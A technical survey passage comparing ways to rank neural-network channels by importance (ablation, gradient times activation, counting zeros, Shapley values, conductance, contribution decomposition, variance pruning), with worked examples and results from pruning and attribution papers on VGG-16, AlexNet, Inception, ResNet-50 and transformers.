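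The choice of baseline may matter less for methods that don't mask parts of the image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines for a variant of integrated gradients and found that none was consistently best. Replacing zeros with uniform noise lowered one quality score from 0.489 to 0.455 on ResNet101, but raised it from 0.591 to 0.618 on EVA-02, a transformer. On a deletion test with ResNet101, baselines including all zeros, all ones and uniform noise scored between 0.325 and 0.329. But these scores are averages over many images, and two baselines can have the same average even if they highlight different parts of each image.

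## Ranking the channels of VGG-16 and AlexNet against their removal

Ablation removes a channel and measures the effect, as occlusion does with part of an image. Engineers prune networks by deleting channels they can do without, which makes the networks smaller and faster, but ablating every channel to find these is slow. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, ablated every channel in VGG-16 and checked how closely several quicker rankings agreed with the result.

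### Removing 4,224 channels, one at a time

They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Birds-200, a set of nearly 6,000 training and 5,700 test photographs of 200 bird species. It classified 72.2% of the test photographs correctly. They then removed each of the 4,224 channels on its own and recorded the change in the loss over the training set. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it rises as that probability falls. The channel whose removal raised the loss most got rank 1. Ranking all the channels this way takes about 25 million forward passes.

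Many removals barely changed the loss, a few raised it a lot, and some lowered it slightly. Median importance fell with depth, but every layer had channels near both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

Removing some channels lowers the loss. Ranking channels by the signed change in loss puts these first in line for deletion, while ranking by the absolute change starts with the channels whose removal changes the loss least. Molchanov and colleagues tried both rankings without retraining the network, and accuracy fell less with the absolute change. They suggest that large individual changes in loss, even decreases, add up to instability. They therefore used the absolute change as their reference.

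The intact network's training loss was 0.0046, so removing channels could lower it by at most that much. The ranking also comes from training images that the network had already learned almost perfectly, and the order might differ on new ones.

### Quicker rankings

The alternatives differ in what they measure:

- Weight norm is the mean of the squared weights in the channel's filter. It needs no pictures at all.
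- Mean activation is the average of the channel's values after ReLU, and a related criterion uses their standard deviation.
- Average percentage of zeros is the share of those values that are exactly zero. A channel with many zeros ranks low.
- Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the channel's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Molchanov and colleagues estimated it by sorting the activations into bins.
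- Gradient times activation multiplies each activation by the derivative of the loss with respect to it.

They also tested Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990 that uses second derivatives of the loss.

Gradient times activation is the only criterion in the list that estimates the effect of removal directly. Write C(h) for the loss as a function of one activation h, with everything else fixed. Removal moves h to zero, which is a step of −h, and a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss after that step:

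```
C(0) ≈ C(h) − h · ∂C/∂h
|C(0) − C(h)| ≈ | h · ∂C/∂h |
```

Removing a channel sets all its M positions to zero at once, so the signed estimates for the positions add up. Molchanov and colleagues average them, take the absolute value, and then average over T pictures:

```
Θ = (1/T) Σ_t | (1/M) Σ_m h_m · ∂C/∂h_m |
```

This first-order Taylor estimate is gradient times input applied inside the network. Scoring all 4,224 channels takes one forward and one backward pass per picture. The estimate is exact, up to the factor 1/M, if the loss is linear between the current activations and zero. Molchanov and colleagues drop the higher-order terms mainly because they take too long to compute.

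Two made-up channels show how the criteria can disagree:

| | Channel P | Channel Q |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at two positions | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Gradients of the loss | −1, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Mean activation | 2.5 | 1 |
| Percentage of zeros | 0% | 50% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.5 | 3 |

Channel P is more active than channel Q and never zero, so both activation criteria rank it first. But the effects of its two positions on the loss nearly cancel, so removing P should change the loss less than removing Q.

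The ranking also depends on where the formula takes the absolute value. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) treats this as a separate choice from whether to use weights or outputs, whether to use values or gradients, and how to scale the result. If we took the absolute value of each of P's terms before adding them, the sum would be 7 instead of 1, and P would rank above Q, which has 6.

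The absolute value is necessary, however, when averaging across pictures. Training pushes the average gradient towards zero, so the signed products average to almost zero. Optimal Brain Damage drops the first-order term for this reason. Taking the absolute value for each picture before averaging keeps information about how widely the products vary. If they follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

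### Agreement with the reference

Molchanov and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For N channels, with dᵢ the difference between channel i's two ranks, it is

```
S = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( N(N² − 1) )
```

S is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. For example, if two rankings of four channels differ only in the order of the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and S is 0.8.

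These are the average correlations within layers, for the bird network and for AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

| Criterion | VGG-16, Birds-200 | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Percentage of zeros | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Mutual information | 0.28 | not given |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.58 |
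| Gradient times activation | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Gradient times activation did best on the bird network and on three other networks adapted to birds or flowers, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.81. On ImageNet it only tied with Optimal Brain Damage, and the weight norm, which is computed without the images, did almost as well. The correlations for the activation criteria fell almost to zero.

Molchanov and colleagues don't explain this fall. One possible explanation is that a network adapted to birds still has channels for furniture and vehicles, which rarely respond to birds and can be removed without harm. A network that has to recognize all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have fewer idle channels, so a low activation would be a weaker sign that a channel is unimportant. Their analysis of the bird network partly fits this explanation, because among the 10% of channels with the lowest gradient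 times activation, that score closely followed the activation. So activation may help to find channels that do nothing but be of little use for ranking the rest.

Spearman correlation also has a weakness here because it treats every change of rank alike. Many channels have almost no effect on the loss, and their order in the reference ranking may be largely noise, so a criterion could find all the important channels and still get a middling score.

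### Comparing channels in different layers

Deleting the 500 least important channels in the whole network requires comparing channels across layers, where the raw values can be misleading. For gradient times activation, this is partly because the values are divided by M. Every channel in a layer has the same M, so the division doesn't change the order within a layer. But M varies between layers. For a picture 224 pixels wide, it is 50,176 in VGG-16's first layer and 196 in its last convolutional layer. On the bird network, the correlation across all layers was only 0.14.

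Molchanov and colleagues divided each value by the square root of the sum of squares in its layer, which raised the correlation to 0.73. Some of this improvement may come from the rescaling itself. Whatever the criterion, the squared values in each layer then add up to 1, so their root mean square is 0.125 in a layer with 64 channels and 0.044 in one with 512. This favours VGG-16's early layers, which have fewer channels and were also more important in the reference ranking.

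The rescaling doesn't always help. On AlexNet with ImageNet, it raised the result for gradient times activation from 0.11 to 0.55 but lowered the result for the weight norm from 0.67 to 0.44. Optimal Brain Damage without rescaling had the best result across layers there, at 0.72.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, report that the rescaling fails in networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, where some values bypass layers. They instead square the first-order estimate and compute it for either the filter's weights or a "gate", a multiplier fixed at 1 that follows the channel. The derivative with respect to the gate is the sum of gradient times activation over all positions, without division by M, so values from different layers are already on the same scale. On ResNets and DenseNets trained on ImageNet, the new estimates correlated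 with the removal ranking at more than 0.93, so the poor result on AlexNet was not due to a general limit of first-order estimates on ImageNet.

### The case for counting zeros

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, proposed choosing which units to delete by the percentage of their outputs that are zero. They argue that a unit whose output is mostly zero adds very little to later layers, so deleting it does little harm. They ran VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found 631 units, counting both channels and fully connected neurons, whose outputs were zero more than 90% of the time. The average percentage of zeros rose from 47% in the first convolutional layer to 93% in the last.

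The first round of pruning removed 24 channels from the last convolutional layer and 619 neurons from the first fully connected layer. Top-five accuracy fell from 88.4% to 85.9%, then rose to 90.3% after retraining. After six rounds, the network had less than half its original parameters and was still more accurate than at the start. But the original network got no extra training, so retraining might account for the gain. Also, nearly all the deleted units were fully connected neurons, so the experiment provides little evidence about channels.

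The correlations for channels are much less favourable. Ranking channels by their zeros did worse than ranking them by mean activation on both networks in the table, and on AlexNet with ImageNet it did not predict the effect of removal. The results for single layers of the bird network may explain why Hu and colleagues had more success. The correlation was 0.10 in the fourth layer but 0.65 in the thirteenth, the convolutional layer they started with.

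Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, ran a more direct test on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They deleted the units of one layer at a time, least important first, and averaged the rise in loss over the deletions. Ranking units by their percentage of zero activations gave an average rise of 0.56, worse than the 0.48 from a random order. Weight norm and gradient times activation both gave 0.47, hardly better than random.

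Counting zeros is a reasonable way to look for dead channels but a poor way to rank live ones, because a channel can be rarely active and still matter to the output. A channel that responds to one wing pattern can be zero on 95% of bird pictures and still be needed to tell two species apart. A channel that is always active may also have no influence, if later layers give it a weight of zero.

### When other channels can stand in

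Like occlusion, the removal ranking makes two channels both look useless if either one is enough, because removal measures whether the network needs a channel while all the others are present, not how much the network uses it.

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured a channel's task relevance and its replaceability separately. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, five times each. Their measure of task relevance is based on the correlation between a channel's average value and the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the next highest. They assessed replaceability within the layer using input capture, which is how strongly the channel's output varies with its input, and peer overlap, which is based on the channel's correlations with the other channels. A channel with high input capture and low peer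 overlap should be hard to replace.

Within layers, the Spearman correlation between input capture and task relevance averaged 0.012. Peer overlap was also nearly unrelated to task relevance. Before training, the correlation between input capture and task relevance was about 0.7 in ResNet-18 and VGG-16, so the two measures separate during training. In a separate set of ResNet-18 runs, however, the correlation was still 0.22 at the end of training.

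Safaai and colleagues then removed 2,720 channels one at a time. Where this raised the loss by more than 0.001, they rebuilt the missing channel as a combination of the eight most useful channels in the same layer. The substitute helped in 84.3% of these cases and reversed a median of 68.7% of the damage. This shows that the other channels contain much of the missing information, but not that the network would use it unaided, because the experimenters supplied the substitute. The replaceability scores predicted the damage from removal only weakly, with correlations below 0.2.

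The difference was clearer in pruning, where Safaai and colleagues compared accuracy over a range of network sizes, matched for computation. The best score based on replaceability beat the best score based on task relevance by 8.0 percentage points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2. However, on VGG-16, plain weight magnitude beat the best replaceability score by 9.7 points. So a channel's relevance to the task is a poor guide to whether it can be deleted, but no score is best for every network.

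Retraining lets the remaining channels compensate further for the removed ones. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained 37,000 models to test whether the loss right after removal predicts performance after retraining. They usually deleted half the channels in each layer, choosing many different sets at random. In the experiments with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and in larger ones, this loss was practically unrelated to performance after retraining. Molchanov and colleagues' pruning of AlexNet on ImageNet is consistent with this. With some retraining after each deletion, choosing channels by gradient times activation beat random deletion by at most 4 points at equal computation.

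This is a serious objection to using the removal ranking for pruning. It matters less for attribution, which concerns what the existing network computes. A channel can be essential to that network even if a retrained one would work without it.

### Shapley values for channels

Shapley values, with the channels as the players, are one remedy for channels that can stand in for one another. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, point out that removing a single channel, like occlusion, measures only what the channel adds when it comes after all the others. In their example, a layer has three units, and accuracy is 90% with all of them and 10% with none. Unit 1 adds 45 points when it comes first, 15 or 35 when it comes second, and 5 when it comes last. Single removal therefore gives it 5 points, while its Shapley value, the average over all six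 orders, is 25.

Ancona and colleagues use a small network whose correct attributions are easier to work out. It computes the maximum of two inputs, each drawn evenly from 0 to 10, with four ReLU units:

```
max(x₁, x₂) = ½·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 0·D
```

Here A, B and C are the first three units, and the output does not depend on D. The loss is the squared error, which is zero for the intact network and averages 50 with all the units removed.

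| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in loss when removed alone | 2.1 | 2.1 | 29.2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 6.25 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 0 |

Gradient times activation scores every channel zero and so cannot rank them, because the network fits perfectly and squared error has zero slope at its minimum. Weight norm and percentage of zeros do not show that D is useless. Single removal gets the order right, but its values add up to 33.3, because removing A and C together raises the error more than the two separate removals combined. Shapley values distribute this extra error among the channels and add up to 50.

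In real networks the advantage depends on the layer. Adamczewski and colleagues searched two small layers for the best sets of one to five channels to keep, then measured how well each ranking's top channels overlapped with them. In the layer with 10 channels, single removal did about as well as exact Shapley values (0.70 and 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match). In the layer with 20, it scored 0.33, against 0.45 for Shapley values estimated from random orders. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues tested repeated removal on the first layer of another small network. At each step they removed the channel whose removal did the least harm, then measured the rest again. When they removed only a few channels, this did almost as well as trying every combination. Measuring again helps because a channel can become more important after the removal of another that could substitute for it.

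In Ancona and colleagues' deletion test on VGG-16, Shapley values gave an average rise in loss of 0.31, compared with 0.47 for the next best criteria. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, ranked 17,216 channels of Inception-v3 by their contribution to accuracy. Removing the top 10 cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random channels did not change it. Their ranking also identified critical channels for four individual classes more effectively than rankings by weight norm, response size or the effect of removing each channel alone. They replaced each removed channel's output with its average instead of zero, so that the next layer still received a signal of the usual size.

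The drawback is the amount of computation. Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, computed the effect of every subset only for layers of up to 25 units, whereas VGG-16 has layers with 512 channels. Larger layers need sampling. Ancona and colleagues used five random orders and 100 pictures, which took 4 to 22 seconds per layer. Ghorbani and Zou stopped sampling a channel once it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100, which reduced the number of samples about tenfold.

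Negative Shapley values identify channels that hurt the network's performance. Ghorbani and Zou removed the most harmful channels from a network that guessed gender from faces, and its accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Ancona and colleagues found units with large positive values on some pictures and large negative values on others, which can cancel out in an average. They therefore ranked units by the mean plus twice the standard deviation. This worked better for pruning, but the scores are no longer Shapley values and don't add up to the total change in loss.

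## What ReLU does to activation rankings: channels in Inception and ResNet-50

Mean activation and the percentage of zeros are both poor predictors of the effect of removing a channel. This is partly because they are computed from the channel's values after ReLU, which hides two pieces of information needed to rank channels by importance.

ReLU makes every activation zero or positive. The layers above a channel determine whether it raises or lowers the class score, so a large activation may be strong evidence for or against the class.

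ReLU also sets every negative pre-activation to zero. A channel may output zero because the image contains nothing relevant to it, or because something in the image suppresses a channel that would normally support the class. Both kinds of channel rank last, even if the missing support is the main reason the class score is low.

### Three channels, ranked four ways

Take a layer with three channels, each with a single position, and a class score that is linear in their activations:

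```
score = 0.1·h₁ + 2·h₂ − 1.5·h₃

                        image         baseline
pre-activations       (2, −3, 1)     (0, 1, 0)
activations           (2,  0, 1)     (0, 1, 0)
score                   −1.3             2
```

The score is 3.3 lower for the image than for the baseline. Here are four ways to divide up the credit or blame, each ranked by absolute value:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Ranks first |
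|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 1 | Channel 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.2 | 0 | −1.5 | Channel 3 |
| Fall in score after zero-ablation | 0.2 | 0 | −1.5 | Channel 3 |
| Gradient times change from baseline | 0.2 | −2 | −1.5 | Channel 2 |

Ranking by activation puts channel 1 first, although the class score hardly depends on it. Gradient times activation accounts for the weights and shows that channel 3 lowers the class score. Zero-ablation gives the same numbers because the score is linear.

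Neither of them can detect channel 2, because it is already at zero and ablating it changes nothing. The last row compares each activation with its baseline value. Channel 2 added 2 points to the score at the baseline and adds none here, so it gets −2. Only the values in this row add up to the full change of −3.3.

Ranking the channels by the absolute value of their pre-activations would put channel 2 first, at −3, but it would be right only by luck. If channel 2's pre-activation were −0.1, the later layers would still receive a zero and its score would be the same, but it would rank last. The useful missing information is the channel's activation at the baseline.

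*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, uses the same comparison to recover the effect of a unit that is active at the baseline but inactive for the input.

The remedy depends on the baseline, however. If channel 2 also had a negative pre-activation at the baseline, its change would be zero and it would drop out of the last row too. Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, give an extreme case, a network that returns 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. One way to write it is

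```
f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
```

When both inputs are 1, they cancel inside each unit, so both units output zero, as they do at the baseline of zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give each input a score of zero. These scores correctly add up to the change in output, which is also zero, but they don't show that the inputs cancelled each other.

### Channels that something in the picture switches off

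Channel 2 is invented, but trained networks contain many channels that could behave this way. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the picture lowers the unit's activation. A network can build such a unit from a positive connection to one feature and a negative connection to another. For example, it can help to recognize an Irish setter by detecting a setter's features and checking that a Sussex spaniel's snout is absent. In the three-channel example, the score could be for "Irish setter" on a picture of a spaniel, and channel 2 could be the unit that the spaniel's snout suppresses.

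Hesse and colleagues tested every channel in the last layer before the classifier of VGG19 and ResNet-50. They took the 100 pictures that activated the channel most and pasted a 48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patches that suppress a channel were those with the lowest value before the activation function. They could not have found these patches after ReLU, where every suppressing patch gives zero. These are the average activations:

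| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Pasting in the least activating patches cut the average activation by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, while pasting in random patches cut it by about 10%. The presence of a pasted square therefore does not explain most of the drop.

This shows that such patches can suppress channels, but not how often suppression determines a prediction. The evidence on that question is qualitative. For channels important to one class, Hesse and colleagues repeatedly found that the suppressing patches came from similar classes, as with border collies and Leonbergers.

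It also limits what a heatmap can show. No attribution of the setter score on a photograph of a setter can highlight a spaniel's snout, because the photograph doesn't contain one. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute the attribution of the setter score on pictures of other classes and look for negative regions. This requires more heatmaps. A negative region can also be noise, so they check the result against the least activating patches.

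### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients from pixels to the units inside a network. Their measure, conductance, is the part of the pixels' attribution that passes through a given unit. For a unit with activation h_j, it follows the straight line from the baseline picture x′ to the picture x and applies the chain rule at each point:

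```
Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x_i dα
```

The sum over pixels makes this look expensive. But the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂h_j/∂xᵢ add up to the rate at which h_j changes along the path, so the formula reduces to

```
Cond_j = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j · dh_j/dα dα
       ≈ Σ_s (gradient at step s) · (h_j at step s − h_j at step s−1)
```

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) derived this version, which needs only ordinary gradients. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the change in activation since the previous step. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). A channel's conductance is the sum over its positions.

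In the three-channel example, the gradients are constant, so the changes add up to the difference between image and baseline. Conductance is therefore (0.2, −2, −1.5), as shown in the last row of the table. When the gradients vary, conductance can correct errors from using a single gradient, such as the jump in gradient times input at the threshold of ReLU(x − 10).

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) introduces a closely related method, internal influence, which averages a unit's gradient over a chosen set of inputs. The set can be one picture, all pictures of a class, or the path from a baseline to a picture. The method doesn't multiply the gradient by the activation or by its change. In the example, internal influence is (0.1, 2, −1.5). Channel 2 again ranks first, but with a positive sign. The sign correctly indicates that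 the score would rise if channel 2 became more active, but it doesn't show that the channel's fall from 1 to 0 lowered the score. Internal influence measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and a plain gradient map differs from integrated gradients in the same way.

Conductance recovers the sign of a channel's effect but only partly solves the problem of silent channels. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline for image networks, but a channel that responds to setters would probably be silent on both a black picture and a picture of a spaniel. Even if the channel fired somewhere along the path from baseline to input, the contributions from its rise and fall would cancel unless the gradient changed in between. Detecting the missing support requires a baseline on which the channel is active, such as a picture of a setter or the average activation over a dataset.

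### One hundred pictures in Inception

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with other measures on GoogLeNet, the first version of the Inception network, trained on ImageNet. For each of 100 validation pictures, they took the score of the top predicted class before softmax and found the ten channels with the highest conductance out of 5,484. They then ablated these channels one at a time, by setting the bias to minus infinity so that ReLU always returned zero, and recorded how far the score fell. They also ran a similar test on a convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. These are the average correlations with the effect of ablation:

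| Measure | Inception, 100 pictures | Review network, 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

In Inception, a channel's activation was almost unrelated to the effect of ablating it. In the review network, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the channels' effects partly cancelled for most texts, so channels with positive activations were pushing the score in opposite directions. Internal influence did even worse than activation in that network. The researchers attribute this to the factors that internal influence leaves out, including the word's numerical code, which was mostly negative.

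Gradient times activation correlated best with ablation, but this test favours it. Ablation sets one channel to zero and keeps every other channel at its value for the picture, and gradient times activation is a linear estimate of the effect of that change. Conductance describes a different change, in which all the channels move together from the baseline to the picture. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore call the high correlation partly an artifact.

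The three-channel example shows how strong this bias can be. Gradient times activation has a correlation of 1 with zero-ablation, compared with 0.40 for conductance and 0.11 for activation. Conductance and zero-ablation disagree only on channel 2, which zero-ablation can't detect. If ablation instead returned each channel to its baseline activation, conductance would match it exactly.

The result also rests on only ten of 5,484 channels, which Dhamdhere and colleagues chose for their high conductance. This leaves out channels with strongly negative conductance, which would test most directly whether a measure gets the sign right. Selecting only high values of a measure also tends to lower its correlation with other variables, which may have lowered conductance's score. It is unclear from the description whether the other three measures were tested on the same ten channels or each on its own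 top ten. Using the same ten would mean the test could not detect important channels that conductance missed, while using separate sets would mean the correlations describe different channels.

The number of channels that must be removed to change a prediction is easier to interpret. Removing channels in order of conductance changed the predicted class after 3.7 channels on average, and only three of the 100 pictures needed more than ten. Removing the top ten channels by internal influence changed the class for only five pictures. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't report this number for gradient times activation, which would be the most important comparison.

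### Ablating to the baseline

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje changed the ablation test to match what conductance is meant to measure. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they set units to their activations on a black image instead of to zero. They did this simultaneously for the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from those values, then compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores.

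For the second convolutional layer, conductance with 100 steps had an average error of 255.7 and took 1,083 seconds. Multiplying the gradient at the picture by the change from baseline gave an error of 255.3 and took 14 seconds. Following the path therefore brought no benefit on this network, and the faster method also allows a choice of baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against relying on the single gradient in general, however, because it fails when units saturate. DeepLIFT with its default rules had an error of only 145.7, although it lacks implementation invariance.

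### Choosing channels that predict a class

Dhamdhere and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use ablation. They took four sets of five ImageNet classes: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. For each class they used about 30 pictures to score the channels and about 20 to test the result. They chose the channels with the highest total scores for any of the five classes, then trained a simple linear classifier on those channels alone. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. This is the accuracy over all four sets, in percent:

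| Measure | 5 channels | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance now beats gradient times activation by 12 points with five channels and by 3 points with twenty. The test sets are small, and internal influence is slightly ahead of conductance on the water vessels with 15 channels, but the overall order is the same for every number of channels. Activation does worst, probably because the most active channels often respond to textures or colours that many classes share.

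This test uses a new classifier that takes the chosen channels as input. High accuracy therefore shows that the channels carry information about the class, but it doesn't show that Inception uses them for its own prediction.

Leino and colleagues kept the original network's upper layers. They chose units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096, and set all the others to zero. One version kept the units with the most positive and most negative influence on a class, and the other kept the most active units. They measured recall, the share of the class's pictures that the network still recognized:

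| Class | Full network | Chosen by influence | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Leino and colleagues matched the full network with as few as 1% of its units when they chose the units by influence. Choosing by activation took at least half the units, and the smallest sets recognized nothing. The size of the gap in the table is less certain, because they tried many combinations of positive and negative units and report the best one for each class. Still, the result suggests that the problems with internal influence on individual inputs matter less when averaging over a class to find units that could drive its score.

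### Contributions across ResNet-50

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, ran this kind of analysis on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures rather than 100. They computed the contributions of ResNet-50's channels with the same calculation as conductance, using ten steps and the highest class score as the output, and added up the contributions across each channel's positions. This took 4.1 hours for all 16 blocks on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version based on a single gradient.

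They first measured how concentrated the contributions were, using the Hoyer index. For a list of n channel values c it is

```
H = ( √n − Σ|c_k| / √(Σ c_k²) ) / ( √n − 1 )
```

H is 0 if all the values are equal in size and 1 if only one is nonzero. Contributions were more concentrated than activations at every depth, and their concentration increased in later blocks. Many channels were therefore active but contributed little to the prediction, and ranking by activation cannot separate them from the few that mattered.

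Melander and colleagues also summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early blocks the two sums were strongly correlated, so a channel that raised the score a lot in some places tended to lower it a lot in others. The correlation weakened with depth, and later channels contributed mostly in one direction. They suggest that early channels work like cells in the retina, which subtract what neighbouring points have in common. Ranking channels by a single total therefore loses more information in the early blocks, where a channel with large opposing effects can have a total near zero.

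Melander and colleagues next used contribution decomposition to look for channels that act together. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few recurring patterns, on the contributions. Each pattern, or mode, assigns weights to the channels. For comparison, they trained the same kind of autoencoder on the activations. For each class, they found the mode most active on that class's pictures, removed the channels with the largest weights in it, and measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random.

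Modes built from contributions needed fewer channels to stop the network from recognizing the target class, and they did less damage to the other class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the spiders and left other classes largely intact. With only those channels kept, the network recognized the spiders and little else. The advantage of using contributions rose sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks.

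Because both sets of modes came from the same procedure, this is good evidence that contributions are better than activations at identifying the channels a class depends on. It doesn't test the claim about silent channels, because Melander and colleagues kept only the positive contributions when they built the modes, and removing a channel that is already at zero would change nothing.

Their results on ViT-B, a transformer, separate the two kinds of information more clearly. The activation modes in its main stream matched the classes more closely than the contribution modes. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels identified from the activation modes hurt the randomly chosen class more than the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some strongly active features represent a class while working against it.

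Like the removals that Safaai and colleagues studied, these tests can understate the contribution of a channel that others can replace.

### When activations are enough

Ranking channels by activation gives nearly the same order as ranking them by contribution if the gradients are roughly equal across channels and the baseline activations are near zero. Activation is also the right measure for studying what a channel responds to, since that doesn't involve the channel's effect on the output. For some kinds of pruning, values after the activation function are better than values before it.

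Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, removed the units whose activations varied least over the training pictures and replaced each with its average activation, μ. The expected squared error of this replacement is the unit's variance:

```
E[ (h − μ)² ] = σ²
```

DeiT-Base, a transformer, had an original accuracy of 81.7%. After half the units in its fully connected layers were removed, its accuracy was 66.4% when the units were chosen by variance after the activation function, but 0.4% when they were chosen by variance before it. Ten rounds of further training raised these accuracies to 81.0% and 77.9%.

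A pre-activation may vary between −8 and −2 while the activation hardly changes, so later layers receive an almost constant value, which a constant can replace. Likewise, in the three-channel example, the difference between −3 and −0.1 had no effect on the score. Variance does not treat zero as "no effect", because it measures how far activations are from the unit's usual value. A unit that is inactive on one picture and active on most others has a high variance, so it is kept.

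The replacement value mattered more than the choice of units. When Berisha and colleagues chose units by variance but didn't replace the removed ones with their averages, accuracy fell to 26.0%. When they used the averages but not the variance ranking, it was 55.2%. They ran the before-and-after comparison only on DeiT-Base, but they also applied the method to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with many fully connected layers. The results there depended heavily on the network's size. Removing half of the units in those layers reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 57.1% in the largest version they tested and from 82.9% to 16.8% in the smallest.

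Plain activation can also beat gradient times activation. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) compared channel scores for pruning language models made up of many specialized subnetworks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model pruned by activation scored 58.2, against 46.3 for the one pruned by gradient times activation. On a set of science questions, the scores were closer, at 40.0 and 38.7. However, pruning removes many channels at once, and a first-order estimate can be accurate for single channels without predicting their combined effect. These results therefore support using activation to prune such models, but they are weak evidence about which score better describes one channel's effect on one output.

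### Functions that let some negative values through

Many newer networks replace ReLU with a function that doesn't cut off every negative value. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, which gives a smooth curve with a shallow dip below zero. Here is channel 2 again, with a pre-activation of −3 for the image and 1 for the baseline:

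| Activation function | Activation for the image | Gradient times activation | Gradient times change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.008 | −1.69 |

With leaky ReLU, zero-ablation can detect the suppressed channel, but it captures less than a quarter of the change. Replacing ReLU with GELU changes almost nothing at a pre-activation of −3. GELU's lowest value, about −0.17, occurs at a pre-activation of about −0.75. At that point, gradient times activation would be −0.34, and channel 2 would rank ahead of channel 1. So under GELU, a mildly suppressed channel can look more important than a strongly suppressed one.

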